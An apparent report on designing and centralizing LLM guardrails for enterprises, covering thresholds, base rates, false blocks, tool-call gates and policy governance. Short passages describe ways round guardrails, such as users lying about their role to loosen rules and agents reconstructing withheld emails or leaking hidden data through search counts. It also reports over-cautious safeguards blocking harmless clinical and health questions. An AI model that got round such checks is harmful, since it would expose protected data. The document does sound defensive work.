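The specialized guardrail did reasonably well on individual rules, but it almost never got the full list right once the policy had exceptions. This is a serious problem for the insurer because its payout rule has an exception for approved claims. Judging one rule at a time restored most of the accuracy at the middle level, but a policy with 29 rules would then need 29 checks per conversation. Someone would also have to match each rule with its exceptions first.

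These percentages aren't rates of correct blocking, because a typical conversation violated about six rules and a model that found only five failed the test despite having ample reason to block. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and experts reviewed only a sample. The test still helps show where policies go wrong. With separate rules, models often matched a keyword and missed that the speaker had denied or merely reported the statement. When a policy had exceptions, they often applied one because a single phrase seemed to fit, even though other parts of the conversation ruled it out.

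More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 on the harder policies but made little difference on the easiest ones. It would not be worth the delay to every customer in a guardrail that runs on every request. The insurer could instead take the exception out of the written policy by having ordinary code check the claim's status and send the guardrail model a simpler rule.

Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents gets its rules from a list of what each agent and its users are allowed to do. Pal and colleagues refine the list by studying the messages the guardrail wrongly approved or blocked and rewriting the entries responsible. They set out to compare this approach with a judge that receives only a general description of the agent, and with a list of prohibited purposes. A list of permitted purposes suits the claims chatbot, which has a narrow job, better than the coding agent, whose users may ask for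 almost anything involving software.

A guardrail that enforces any policy it is given will also enforce a bad one. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) distinguishes whether a model applies a criterion correctly from whether anyone should apply that criterion. An adult website with strict age checks may reasonably allow legal sexual content, so a guardrail shouldn't reject every permissive policy, but it shouldn't accept one that enables abuse. The paper doesn't solve this problem. At the insurer, a person outside the application team could review each policy before the gateway accepts it.

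### Inferring the job from the system prompt

Off-topic detection is easier to centralize because the system prompt already describes what the application is for. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, developed a detector that uses this description. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines a message as off-topic if it falls outside the domain or scope in the system prompt. The same question about hospital treatment could therefore be acceptable in a health assistant and off-topic in a legal one.

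The developers had no real conversations to train on, so they used a language model to generate system prompts for many kinds of application, with both on-topic and off-topic messages for each. They trained two types of classifier on these prompt-message pairs. One converts the system prompt and the user's message into separate lists of numbers and compares them. The other processes both texts together, so it can account for how particular words in one relate to the other.

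A gateway could run either type for every application without developers having to write another policy. With the first type, it could also save time by storing the numbers for each system prompt and reusing them.

The method depends on how well the system prompt describes the application's job. "You are a helpful assistant for our customers" gives the detector almost nothing to compare messages with, but a developer might write that because the application's screens already limit what customers can do. The GovTech developers also list very short or vague messages as difficult cases. "Yes, please" is on-topic or off-topic depending on the question before it, so the detector may need the earlier turns.

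### Who vouches for the context

If a guardrail relaxes a rule for certain users, attackers have a reason to lie about who they are. A customer could type "I'm a claims handler, and this claim is approved." If the guardrail reads the assembled prompt, that sentence might appear near genuine facts that the chatbot added.

A model may also distrust context that is true. In Choi and Kwon's main experiment, 12 language models first chose the right action in a written scenario, then received an update that made a different action right. The models kept their original choice in about a third of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its failures that the researchers examined. Choi and Kwon consider this suspicion excessive but acknowledge that a written update can look like prompt injection.

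Important facts are safer when they come from a source that neither the user nor the model can write to. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a system that does this for workspaces, which keep different customers' or teams' data separate. The application takes the workspace from the page the user is on and attaches it to every request, so the model never chooses it. The server then checks that the signed-in user may use that workspace. The database layer also limits every read and write to the same workspace, so a mistake in an earlier step shouldn't expose another customer's data.

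PayPal uses signed tokens for internal platforms that call its gateway on behalf of employees. When an employee signs in to a platform through the company's login system, a separate service issues a token that names the employee and the platform. The platform can't substitute a different employee, and the token expires no later than the sign-in it came from. The gateway can verify the signature without contacting the service each time. Vendrell Farreny and Jordà Roca's proposed firewall would also connect to a company's identity system, to enforce roles and limits on tools. Even their basic version, for a medium-sized company's chatbot, includes this connection.

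A signature proves only what the issuer checked. The insurer's gateway could verify which customer had signed in, but it would still depend on the chatbot to label an uploaded letter as the customer's and not as official policy wording. The insurer could limit the damage from a wrong label by letting unverified context make a rule stricter but never looser. For example, the gateway could apply stricter rules as soon as the chatbot reported that a user might be a child, but it would require a signed token before showing more data to a user the chatbot reported as a claims handler.

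### A gate that needs typed data

A check on tool calls can use more precise context than a check on text if the tools describe their data. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) built a gate between an agent and its tools that checks both the calls and the results. They all work at the data company Redpanda, which runs a production version of the gate.

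The platform passes the calling agent's identity to the gate separately from the arguments the agent writes, so the agent can't pose as another. A component called a connector then translates the call into typed data that identifies the agent, the action, the resource, and the records and fields involved. The gate can deny the call, hold it for approval, or narrow it, for example by adding a filter to a search. When the result comes back, the gate can drop whole records, remove fields, or mask values before the agent receives it.

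The data owner sets a limit on what any agent may do, and each agent's own policy can only tighten that limit. The agent's developers can therefore supply detailed rules for its job but cannot give it extra access.

At the insurer, this gate could let the chatbot retrieve a claim's status and payout while removing the medical notes. The connector would identify the notes as a field, so the gate wouldn't have to recognize medical language.

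The gate can control only what the connector exposes in this form. In a 2026 survey that Millstone and colleagues cite, 234 of 1,856 tools (about 13%) on 100 popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to change the server or maintain a separate description that matches what the server returns, and a mistake in that description can leave a field unprotected. If a police statement arrives as one long piece of text, the gate can remove all of it or search it for patterns, but it has no separate field for the witness's address.

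The researchers tested a simplified version on simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and support requests. The full experiment had 71 tasks, four models and 3,621 trials. They counted a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in the agent's answer, or a forbidden change took effect.

With written instructions alone, agents failed in 57.6% of trials. Adding the gate reduced this to 0.2%. The reduction is 41.2 percentage points if groups of similar tasks, which varied in size, are given equal weight. The instructions alone reduced exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the agent in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the instructions.

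A guardrail that reviewed the agent's written output was much less effective for the same reason. In a comparison using one of the four models, agents with this reviewer failed in 58.6% of trials, while agents with the gate never failed. The reviewer could withhold an answer, but only after the agent had received the data or made the change.

The gate also stopped some requested work. By one judge model's scoring, agents completed 79.1% of tasks without the gate and 60.9% with it, although many of the tasks completed without it involved a violation. The gate raised the share of tasks completed without any violation from 22.0% to 58.9%. The researchers chose mostly tasks in which the gate should intervene (all but five of the 71), so the results don't show how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

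Four answers contained a protected email address that the gate had withheld. The agents had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent searched on the hidden email field and reported how many records matched each search term. The gate removed the addresses from the results, but the counts still revealed part of their contents.

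## Why one blocking threshold does not suit every application

Many guardrails return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for blocking a request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are in an application and how serious each kind of mistake is there, so two applications may need very different thresholds for the same guardrail.

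### Deriving the cut-off

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more often that score occurs among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If 10% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless requests get a certain score, its likelihood ratio is 10.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle for such decisions, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Blocking has a cost only if the request is harmless, and letting it through has a cost only if the request is harmful. The guardrail should therefore block when

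P(harmful | score) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | score) × cost of a false block

Let π be the share of the application's requests that are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request with this score is harmful are π ÷ (1 − π) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting this and rearranging gives the cut-off:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (cost of a false block ÷ cost of a miss)

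Here is the calculation for two of the insurer's applications, with made-up numbers:

| | Claims chatbot | Injury-report tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are harmful (π) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Cost of a miss, relative to a false block | 50 | 5 |
| Calculation | 99 × 1/50 | 9,999 × 1/5 |
| Cut-off | About 2 | About 2,000 |

The chatbot can change payout accounts, and anyone can attack it. Only claims handlers use the report tool, and each time it wrongly blocks a request, a handler has to summarize a report by hand. The chatbot should therefore block a request with a likelihood ratio of 100, while the report tool should allow it. No single cut-off is best for both, and a compromise of 60 would be too high for the chatbot and too low for the report tool.

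Converting scores into probabilities for each application would account for the difference in π, but not the difference in costs. The chatbot should block requests with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful, while the report tool should block only those with more than about a 17% chance.

The same score can also have a different likelihood ratio in each application. Suppose a violence check scores 60% of violent threats above 0.8, along with 0.1% of harmless chatbot messages and 20% of harmless injury reports. A score above 0.8 then has a likelihood ratio of 600 in the chatbot but only 3 in the injury-report tool.

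### When most blocks are mistakes

Suppose the insurer uses one detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For every million requests, the results would be:

| | Claims chatbot | Injury-report tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 9,000 | 90 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | About 48% | About 0.9% |

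The detector is equally accurate in both applications, but harmful requests are so rare in the report tool that false blocks far outnumber correct ones.

The detector's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% ÷ 1%), which is above the chatbot's cut-off and far below the report tool's. Blocking is worthwhile in the chatbot even though about half the blocks are mistakes. In the report tool, blocking would prevent as much harm as 450 false blocks cause, but it would produce 9,999 false blocks, so the insurer would be better off without it. If a warning prevented as much harm as a block but did only a hundredth as much harm when wrong, the cut-off in the report tool would fall to 20 and the detector would be worth using.

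Stefan Axelsson described this effect in 2000 for systems that detect network intrusions. Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that security researchers still did not clearly understand how low a false alarm rate has to be.

Published accuracy figures can hide the problem because test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They calculated how one of their detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. The detector ranked a hijacked session above a normal one 88% of the time, but only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of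 harmless sessions moved the share of correct alerts between 3.9% and 11.7%.

A threshold that worked in testing may also produce more false alarms in use. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email classifier that is as accurate as the insurer's detector. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day. If the real rate is 1.5%, it sends them 750.

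### How false blocks add up in agents

An agent's task can fail because of a single false block. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5% of calls and the errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a 50-call task is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Errors often aren't independent, because calls in the same task share vocabulary, files and history. If errors cluster, the guardrail interrupts fewer tasks but interrupts each one more often. The share of tasks interrupted can range from 0.5%, if the guardrail blocks every call in the tasks it interrupts, to 25%, if it never blocks more than one call in the same task. The estimate that assumes independent errors is therefore close to the worst case for the number of tasks affected.

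Clustering makes retries less useful, however. If the insurer's coding agent is working on a file of sample attacks for a security test, the guardrail may block every request that includes the file, so restarting the task may not help.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect with prompt-injection detectors on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a model or an attacker, so every tool output was harmless. A task counted as stopped if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The third column below estimates what the result would be if errors were independent, using the average number of outputs per task (3.5 in AgentDojo and 2.3 in τ-bench).

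| Detector and tasks | Outputs flagged | Tasks stopped if errors were independent | Tasks actually stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), AgentDojo | 0.6% | 2% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v1, τ-bench | 5.1% | 11% | 6.8% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Horizon-Labs, τ-bench | 0.7% | 2% | 1.6% |

Assuming that errors are independent is a good approximation for some detectors but too pessimistic for others. ProtectAI v1's errors were spread out in AgentDojo but clustered in τ-bench, so a team can't assume that either pattern will hold for its own agent.

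Horizon-Labs was one of the best detectors in the study, with no false alarms on AgentDojo. But these tasks were short. If errors were independent, its false-alarm rate of 0.7% per output on τ-bench would interrupt about 30% of tasks with 50 tool outputs.

### False blocks on specialist text

Several studies have measured how often guardrails block harmless text from specialist fields, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers chose that text.

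*TRIDENT* (2025) used 2,000 ordinary questions from each of law, finance and medicine. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 harmless clinical questions based on US medical licensing exams. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested 1,805 general prompts, including 1,000 from a set designed to expose excessive refusals.

Other researchers chose harder cases. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes generated requests that break legal-profession rules, along with versions rewritten to comply while staying on the same topic. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) contains 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts, and many of these prompts use the same words as attacks.

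| Harmless text | Guardrail | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts (*HE-Guardrail*) | Llama Guard | 1.8% |
| Law, finance and medicine questions (*TRIDENT*) | Several guardrail models | Under 1.2% |
| Clinical questions (Li and colleagues) | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 7.4% |
| | ShieldGemma (2B) | 5.3% |
| | Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 3.8% |
| | OpenAI's moderation service | 0.2% |
| Requests based on California Bar rules (Kang and colleagues) | Llama Guard 4 | 63% |
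| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 11% |
| Security-related prompts (Shire and Kim) | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 15% |
| | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 18% |
| | ProtectAI | 22% |
| | DeBERTa-PI | 80% |

The *TRIDENT* results show that specialist vocabulary alone doesn't always cause many false blocks. False blocks become more common when harmless text resembles what the guardrail is meant to block. For example, Llama Guard blocked a clinical question about which drugs control breathing distress in dying patients. The legal and security figures come from deliberately difficult text, so they overstate the false-block rate for most applications. They are more relevant to applications that routinely handle such text, like tools for security analysts.

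A low false-block rate can also come at the expense of detection. In Li and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation service caught only 46% of 1,100 harmful medical requests, while Llama Guard caught 98.6%. If both guardrails were equally accurate on the insurer's traffic, the better choice would depend on the application. The following table shows the total cost per 10,000 requests, using the earlier values of π and the cost of a miss, with one false block as the unit:

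| | Claims chatbot | Injury-report tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | About 800 | About 740 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | About 2,700 | About 23 |
| No blocking | 5,000 | 5 |

Llama Guard is the best of the three options for the chatbot and the worst for the report tool, where not blocking costs least.

Even with the same guardrail and threshold, the share of text blocked also depends on the type of text. In Shire and Kim's test, a simple word-based detector blocked none of 250 harmless medical texts but 25% of 250 harmless legal ones. Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. The insurer therefore couldn't use results from the chatbot's messages to predict how many of the coding agent's tool outputs the same detector would block.

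### When changing the threshold isn't enough

A new threshold helps only if harmful and harmless requests get different scores. Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tried every threshold, but no detector could keep good overall accuracy while blocking 10% or fewer of the security-related prompts from public collections. One detector gave about a third of the harmless security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9, so moving the threshold slightly wouldn't have let them through.

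In AgentDojo, PIGuard gave the harmless output "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. When Liu raised PIGuard's threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of injections. At the same false alarm rate, Horizon-Labs, whose training data included attacks planted in tool outputs, caught 82.2%. A team with PIGuard's results would need to use a different detector or retrain PIGuard on text like the team's own.

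Some guardrail models leave almost no room to adjust the blocking threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning model's scores were effectively zero or one. With false blocks limited to 1%, the model caught about 90% less harmful content. A gateway team that wants to offer each application its own threshold should therefore check how a model's scores are distributed before choosing the model.

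### Uniform settings and shared locations

At Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues used GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud to summarize hospital notes. The default filter blocked some prompts as violent, a problem much like the one the insurer's report tool would face. They fixed it with a custom filter configuration on the hospitals' own model endpoints, as described in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026). In an earlier study, *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Microsoft's filter blocked 3 of 200 emergency-department notes, and the researchers left those notes out.

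The hospitals' solution shows that the problem was the filter's setting, not its location. If the insurer copied an unsuitable violence threshold into a library inside its report tool, the library would block the same reports as the gateway. A gateway with a separate threshold for the report tool would let them through, though it might still make mistakes for a different reason, its lack of application context.

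Products for central checking often support configurable thresholds. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows that the company's detect-only checks score each category of harmful content separately, so an application can use a different threshold for each. According to agentgateway's *Azure AI Content Safety*, its proxy blocks text that exceeds configured thresholds. For the Azure filter, Microsoft suggests changing severity levels, adding blocklists or creating custom categories.

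A central service can also collect more labeled data. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the report tool would have to process about a million requests to receive 100 harmful ones. The gateway could collect that many much sooner by pooling examples from every application, and use them to estimate how many attacks the detector misses.

Each application needs its own sample of harmless requests. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI in hospitals, recommends starting in shadow mode and collecting at least a few hundred cases for each clinical process and hospital unit. Independent clinicians then review a sample, including extra cases near the cut-off, and the team repeats the exercise whenever the AI model or policies change.

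A few hundred test cases are enough to reveal a badly chosen threshold, but not to confirm a very low false-block rate. If a guardrail blocks none of 300 harmless requests, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. At the report tool's cut-off of 2,000, a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests may block at most 0.045% of harmless ones. Confirming a rate that low would take about 6,700 harmless requests with no false blocks.

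Some categories justify one strict threshold everywhere. If a check looks for exact copies of the insurer's production passwords, almost every match is real, so cut-offs of 2 and 2,000 would lead to the same decisions. A strict threshold can also make sense when a miss would be catastrophic in any application, because even many false blocks would do less harm than one miss.

Anthropic took the second approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A deliberately cautious safeguard rerouted requests that seemed related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, entered 500 health questions and found that the safeguard rerouted 48.6% of them, including 32 of 36 about cancer. It rerouted "Can low blood pressure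 cause blue lips?" but not the same question about high blood pressure. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of all sessions and the second is a share of individual health questions. Rerouting is milder than refusing, which makes a strict threshold easier to justify.

A gateway-wide average can similarly hide a serious problem in one application. If the report tool made up 5% of the insurer's traffic and had a false-block rate of 10%, while everything else had a rate of 0.5%, the gateway's overall rate would be just under 1%.

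## How rules are kept consistent and exceptions granted

Once a company lets applications use different thresholds, it needs a way to tell deliberate differences from accidental ones. The insurer's injury-report tool may have a high violence threshold because someone determined that it needs one, or because a developer raised it to get through a demonstration and never changed it back.

### How embedded rules drift apart

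Suppose the insurer's security team writes a sound guardrail configuration, and developers copy it into each new application. A year later, every team says that it uses the company guardrail, but the settings could look like this:

| | Claims chatbot | Injury-report tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the guardrail library | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recognizes the new policy-number format | Yes | No | No |
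| Time limit for the check | 500 ms | 5 s | 200 ms |
| If the check runs out of time | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |

The differences came from ordinary development decisions. The report tool's developers postponed an upgrade during a redesign. The coding agent's developers shortened the time limit after complaints about delays, then chose to let requests through when a check timed out because blocking them had stopped everyone's work for a morning. If a check takes 300 ms, the chatbot and the report tool wait for the result, while the coding agent sends the prompt unchecked.

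A shared package, as in OpenAI's sample, is better than copying code because the security team can correct a mistake in one place. But the correction reaches an application only when its developers install the new version and release the application again. A new version of the package also doesn't change any time limits set in the application's own code.

Companies that sell governance software often describe this problem. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who all work at SuperAgentX AI, write in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* that separately built controls lead to duplicated rules and inconsistent enforcement. They offer this as the reason for their own architecture, not as a finding. No published study seems to have measured how much guardrails within one company come to differ, so the evidence must come from related research.

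Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. One AI agent listed the constraints each place should enforce, using a description of its purpose but not the code. Another listed the constraints the code did enforce, and human reviewers checked the results. The programs had checks before and after the call in 82% of places, but they failed to meet 63% of the expected constraints. Only 5.3% of places met all of them. The coding agent CodeWhale, for example, checked whether a reply contained runnable code but not whether anyone had approved running it.

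The researchers also attacked running systems through 60 of the weaknesses they had found. They succeeded with 38, and enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all of those attacks. The 40 systems are unrelated projects, so these results don't measure drift. But the results suggest that readers can learn little about what each application checks from a list of applications that "have guardrails".

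Policy as code means writing rules as files that a program can evaluate and developers can version like software. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) covers 399 public code repositories that use it. The study examined which tools the projects use, for what purposes and in what combinations, but not whether copies of a rule diverge. Only about 1% of the repositories were for operating machine-learning systems.

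Better data exist on delays in updating software packages. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security fixes in the packages they depend on. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of using Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates automatically. It was 73.2 days where Dependabot proposed security fixes, and 10.4 days where developers had also configured it to propose ordinary new versions. Teams that configure Dependabot this way may already be more diligent, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

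In the middle group, 46.9% of the fixes arrived more than 90 days late. If the 36 applications with the insurer's guardrail library updated at that pace, about 17 would still lack a correction after three months. The insurer could be faster than a collection of public projects because it can order its teams to update.

An application's release schedule also affects how soon it gets a new rule. Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats*, studied updates to Log4j, a Java logging library with a notorious vulnerability. Projects that released new versions more often tended to fix severe problems sooner. So a chatbot the insurer releases every week would probably get a new rule long before a report tool it releases twice a year.

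Some teams delay updates on purpose. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a waiting period that protects projects from attackers who publish a tampered version of a package. If the insurer used this setting, it could exclude its own guardrail package so that the security team's rules weren't delayed too.

### A rule change at PayPal

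At PayPal, every copy of the gateway gets its rules from one store. Suppose a business unit's administrator wants to raise the unit's monthly spending cap per person from $300 to $500 for one family of models. Sasidharan and colleagues describe a process with these steps:

1. **Edit.** The administrator signs in with a company account and enters the new cap. This role can change rules only for the administrator's own unit.
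2. **Validation.** The control plane, which manages the rules but doesn't handle requests, tests the change against the rules that the gateway enforces. In company-wide policies, for example, a monthly cap must exceed the weekly cap, so typing $50 instead of $500 would probably produce an error.
3. **Approval.** The request waits in a queue, with no effect, until a company-wide administrator approves it. Nobody can approve their own request, and a rejection must include a comment. An approval can be tied to the exact text that the approver read, so the system detects any later edit.
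4. **Saving.** The control plane stores the new rule along with a record of the change. The rule can also wait until midnight in a chosen time zone.
5. **Bundling.** A program turns the stored rules into a versioned bundle, which also contains a snapshot of the organization chart. The same stored data always produces the same bundle.
6. **Polling.** Each copy of the gateway regularly asks whether the bundle has changed. If so, it downloads the new one and switches to it without restarting. If the new bundle fails to load, the gateway keeps the last good one.

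The control plane distinguishes the saved revision from the enforced revision, because a rule doesn't take effect as soon as someone saves it. Without that distinction, an administrator who saved the new cap and tested it a few seconds later might conclude that it didn't work. The copies poll separately, so two of them could also briefly enforce different revisions. This inconsistency probably lasts minutes at most, while an outdated library can stay in use for months. However, a faulty rule can spread to the copies as quickly as a correct one.

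New controls start in shadow mode. This matters especially for PayPal's budgets, because a new budget counts spending from earlier in the same month. If an administrator switched on a $300 cap on the 20th, anyone who had already spent $350 that month would lose access immediately. Administrators can also test a draft rule against current spending, or try a rule on a small group for a fixed period.

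The insurer could distribute rules this way without a gateway. Foalem and colleagues note that a policy engine can run as a library inside an application or as a sidecar, and each copy could poll for the same bundle. This would keep the rules consistent with local enforcement, but the time limits in each application's code could still come to differ.

### Separating the decision from its effects

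PayPal evaluates its rules with Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rule engine. For each request, the gateway collects facts such as who is calling, which model they want, who they report to and how much they have spent. It sends these to OPA in a single document. OPA returns a decision, such as "block", and the limit that led to it. The gateway then refuses the request, updates its counters and queues any email.

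In this arrangement OPA is a pure function, meaning it changes nothing outside itself and always returns the same decision for the same facts and rules. PayPal's engineers can therefore test a rule with made-up facts, or preview a proposed change without affecting live traffic. When they replaced an older engine with OPA, they ran both side by side and compared their decisions.

These policies mostly govern access to models and spending. Data protection has separate settings for each use case, and Sasidharan and colleagues don't trace a change to one of those settings through the six steps. The process would still work for content rules if the gateway supplied a classifier's results as facts:

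```
facts:     application   = claims-chatbot
           violence      = 0.83
           personal data = phone number
rules:     block if violence is above 0.90
           mask phone numbers
decision:  mask
```

OPA still makes the same decision when given the same facts, but one of those facts, the violence score, comes from a classifier outside OPA. If the insurer replaced that classifier, the same prompt might score 0.95, and the gateway would block it even though nobody had changed a rule. The bundle should therefore specify the classifier's version as well as the threshold.

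Validation is also weaker for content rules. Software can confirm that a threshold is between 0 and 1, but not that 0.90 is right for injury reports. The effects of a change are also harder to preview. PayPal can calculate the effect of a draft budget from spending totals it already has. The insurer could test a new threshold on stored scores, but to test a new classifier it would need the old prompts, which contain medical notes it may not want to keep. Shadow mode on live traffic avoids the need for an archive of prompts, but someone still has to read a sample of the flagged prompts to see which blocks would have been mistakes.

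### Combining central and local rules

A central rule and an application's own rule can return different verdicts on the same text. The simplest solution is to apply the stricter one. If the possible verdicts, from mildest to strictest, are allow, mask and block, then

final verdict = max(central verdict, local verdict)

The central rules form a policy floor, a minimum that every application must apply and may only tighten. For example, if a central rule masks phone numbers, an application that would allow them gets the masked text, and one that would block them can still do so.

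The drawback is that false blocks add up. If the central rule wrongly blocks 1% of an application's harmless requests and the local rule wrongly blocks 0.5%, together they block between 1% and 1.5%, depending on how much they overlap. The developers can't bring the total below 1% by changing the local rule, because only the central team can fix the central rule's mistakes.

PayPal uses this approach for access to models but not for spending. A business unit can switch off a model for its own staff, but can't switch on one that the company has locked. Pilot programs are an exception because they can use their own lists to set access for the people enrolled. For spending, an approved local cap replaces the company's cap, even if it is higher, as long as it stays within any limit the company has locked. If the company cap is $300 and the locked maximum is $600, a unit could get a $500 cap but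 not a $700 one. The company can also lock an exact value, which no unit can change.

Locked limits would work for some content rules too. The insurer could let each application choose a violence threshold between 0.50 and 0.95 and lock the personal-data rule completely. The report tool's developers could then choose 0.95 themselves. But if the classifier scores ordinary injury reports at 0.98, no permitted threshold is high enough and the tool needs an exception.

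### Exempting the injury-report tool

The exception should remove the rule against graphic injuries and leave the others in force. The insurer could record it like this:

```
rule:         graphic-injury
application:  injury-report-tool
covers:       prompts and answers
reason:       the tool summarizes injury reports
owner:        head of claims systems
approved by:  security team
expires:      30 June 2027
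```

The gateway identifies the tool by its credential, so the public chatbot can't use the exception. The exception covers answers because a summary of an injury report also describes the injury. If a handler submits a report that reads "The saw severed two fingers. Call the claimant on 07700 900461," the gateway lets the description through and masks the phone number.

The exception has to take effect before the gateway combines the rules:

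```
rules   = central_rules - exempted_rules(application, today)
verdict = strictest(rules + local_rules)
```

If the gateway instead treated the exception as one more verdict of "allow", the graphic-injury rule would still win, because "block" is stricter.

An exception can't be narrower than the categories the guardrail offers. If one violence category covers both injuries and threats, exempting a claims tool so that it can process descriptions of injuries also lets through threats against claims handlers. The tool's developers could add their own check for threats.

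Azure Policy, Microsoft's system for rules about cloud resources, has a useful format for exemptions. An exemption applies to a particular resource or group of resources, and can cover one rule in a larger set. It is either "mitigated", if something else achieves the rule's purpose, or a "waiver", if the company temporarily accepts the gap. The report tool's exemption would be mitigated if the tool had its own check for threats, and a waiver if it didn't. To create an exemption, someone needs permission to write exemptions for the resource and a separate permission on the policy assignment.

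Azure Policy makes the expiry date optional and doesn't require the name of a requester or approver. The insurer should require an owner and an expiry date, because the developer who asked for the exception may leave and a newer classifier may make the exception unnecessary. The gateway should also warn the owner a few weeks before the exception expires. Otherwise, claims handlers would find out only when the gateway started blocking their reports again on 1 July.

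### Policy floors from the cloud providers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer ways to set minimum guardrails across many applications, but their minimums aren't equally binding.

Google's Model Armor stores filter settings in templates. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, nobody can create or update a template that is less strict than the floor. A company can set floors for the whole organization, for a folder of projects, or for one project. But if the floors conflict, the one set at the lower level takes precedence, and a project can replace or disable the floor it inherits. The floor is therefore a real minimum only if the company doesn't let application teams change floor settings.

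The template check also doesn't validate the settings for Sensitive Data Protection, which finds personal data, so the insurer couldn't rely on the check for the personal-data rule. A project can also apply its floor directly to Gemini model calls, either to block violations or only to detect them.

Amazon Bedrock can enforce guardrails across a company's AWS accounts, a feature that became generally available in April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). Administrators choose a guardrail that applies automatically to model calls through Bedrock, and can exclude particular models. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that a call can be subject to an organization-wide guardrail, an account's guardrail and one named in the request. All three run, and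 the most restrictive control applies.

The report tool's developers therefore couldn't lift an organization-wide violence rule by naming a milder guardrail in their requests. The insurer's administrators could give the tool its own account and attach a different policy there. According to AWS's *Inheritance operators*, a lower-level policy can overwrite inherited values unless the higher-level policy locks them.

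This solution would bring back a form of drift, because the tool's guardrail would contain a second copy of the personal-data rule and the security team would have to update both. It would be better to put only the personal-data rule in the organization-wide guardrail, and put the violence rule in a separate guardrail for the accounts that need it. The report tool's account would not have the second guardrail. AWS charges for each enforced guardrail, so accounts with both might cost more.

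Member accounts can't edit the enforced guardrail, because the policy refers to a fixed version of it. To change a rule, the security team creates a new version and updates the policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* recommends attaching a policy to a few accounts first, since a malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call in the targeted accounts fail.

In Microsoft Foundry, a company can set minimum guardrail controls for the models its teams have deployed and exempt particular deployments or groups of resources. Microsoft describes a dashboard that lists violations, with a "Fix now" button that opens the settings for someone to correct. According to Microsoft's policy reference, Azure's built-in rules for minimum content filtering, which are in preview, can only audit a deployment or be switched off. The rule restricting which models a team may deploy can also block a deployment.

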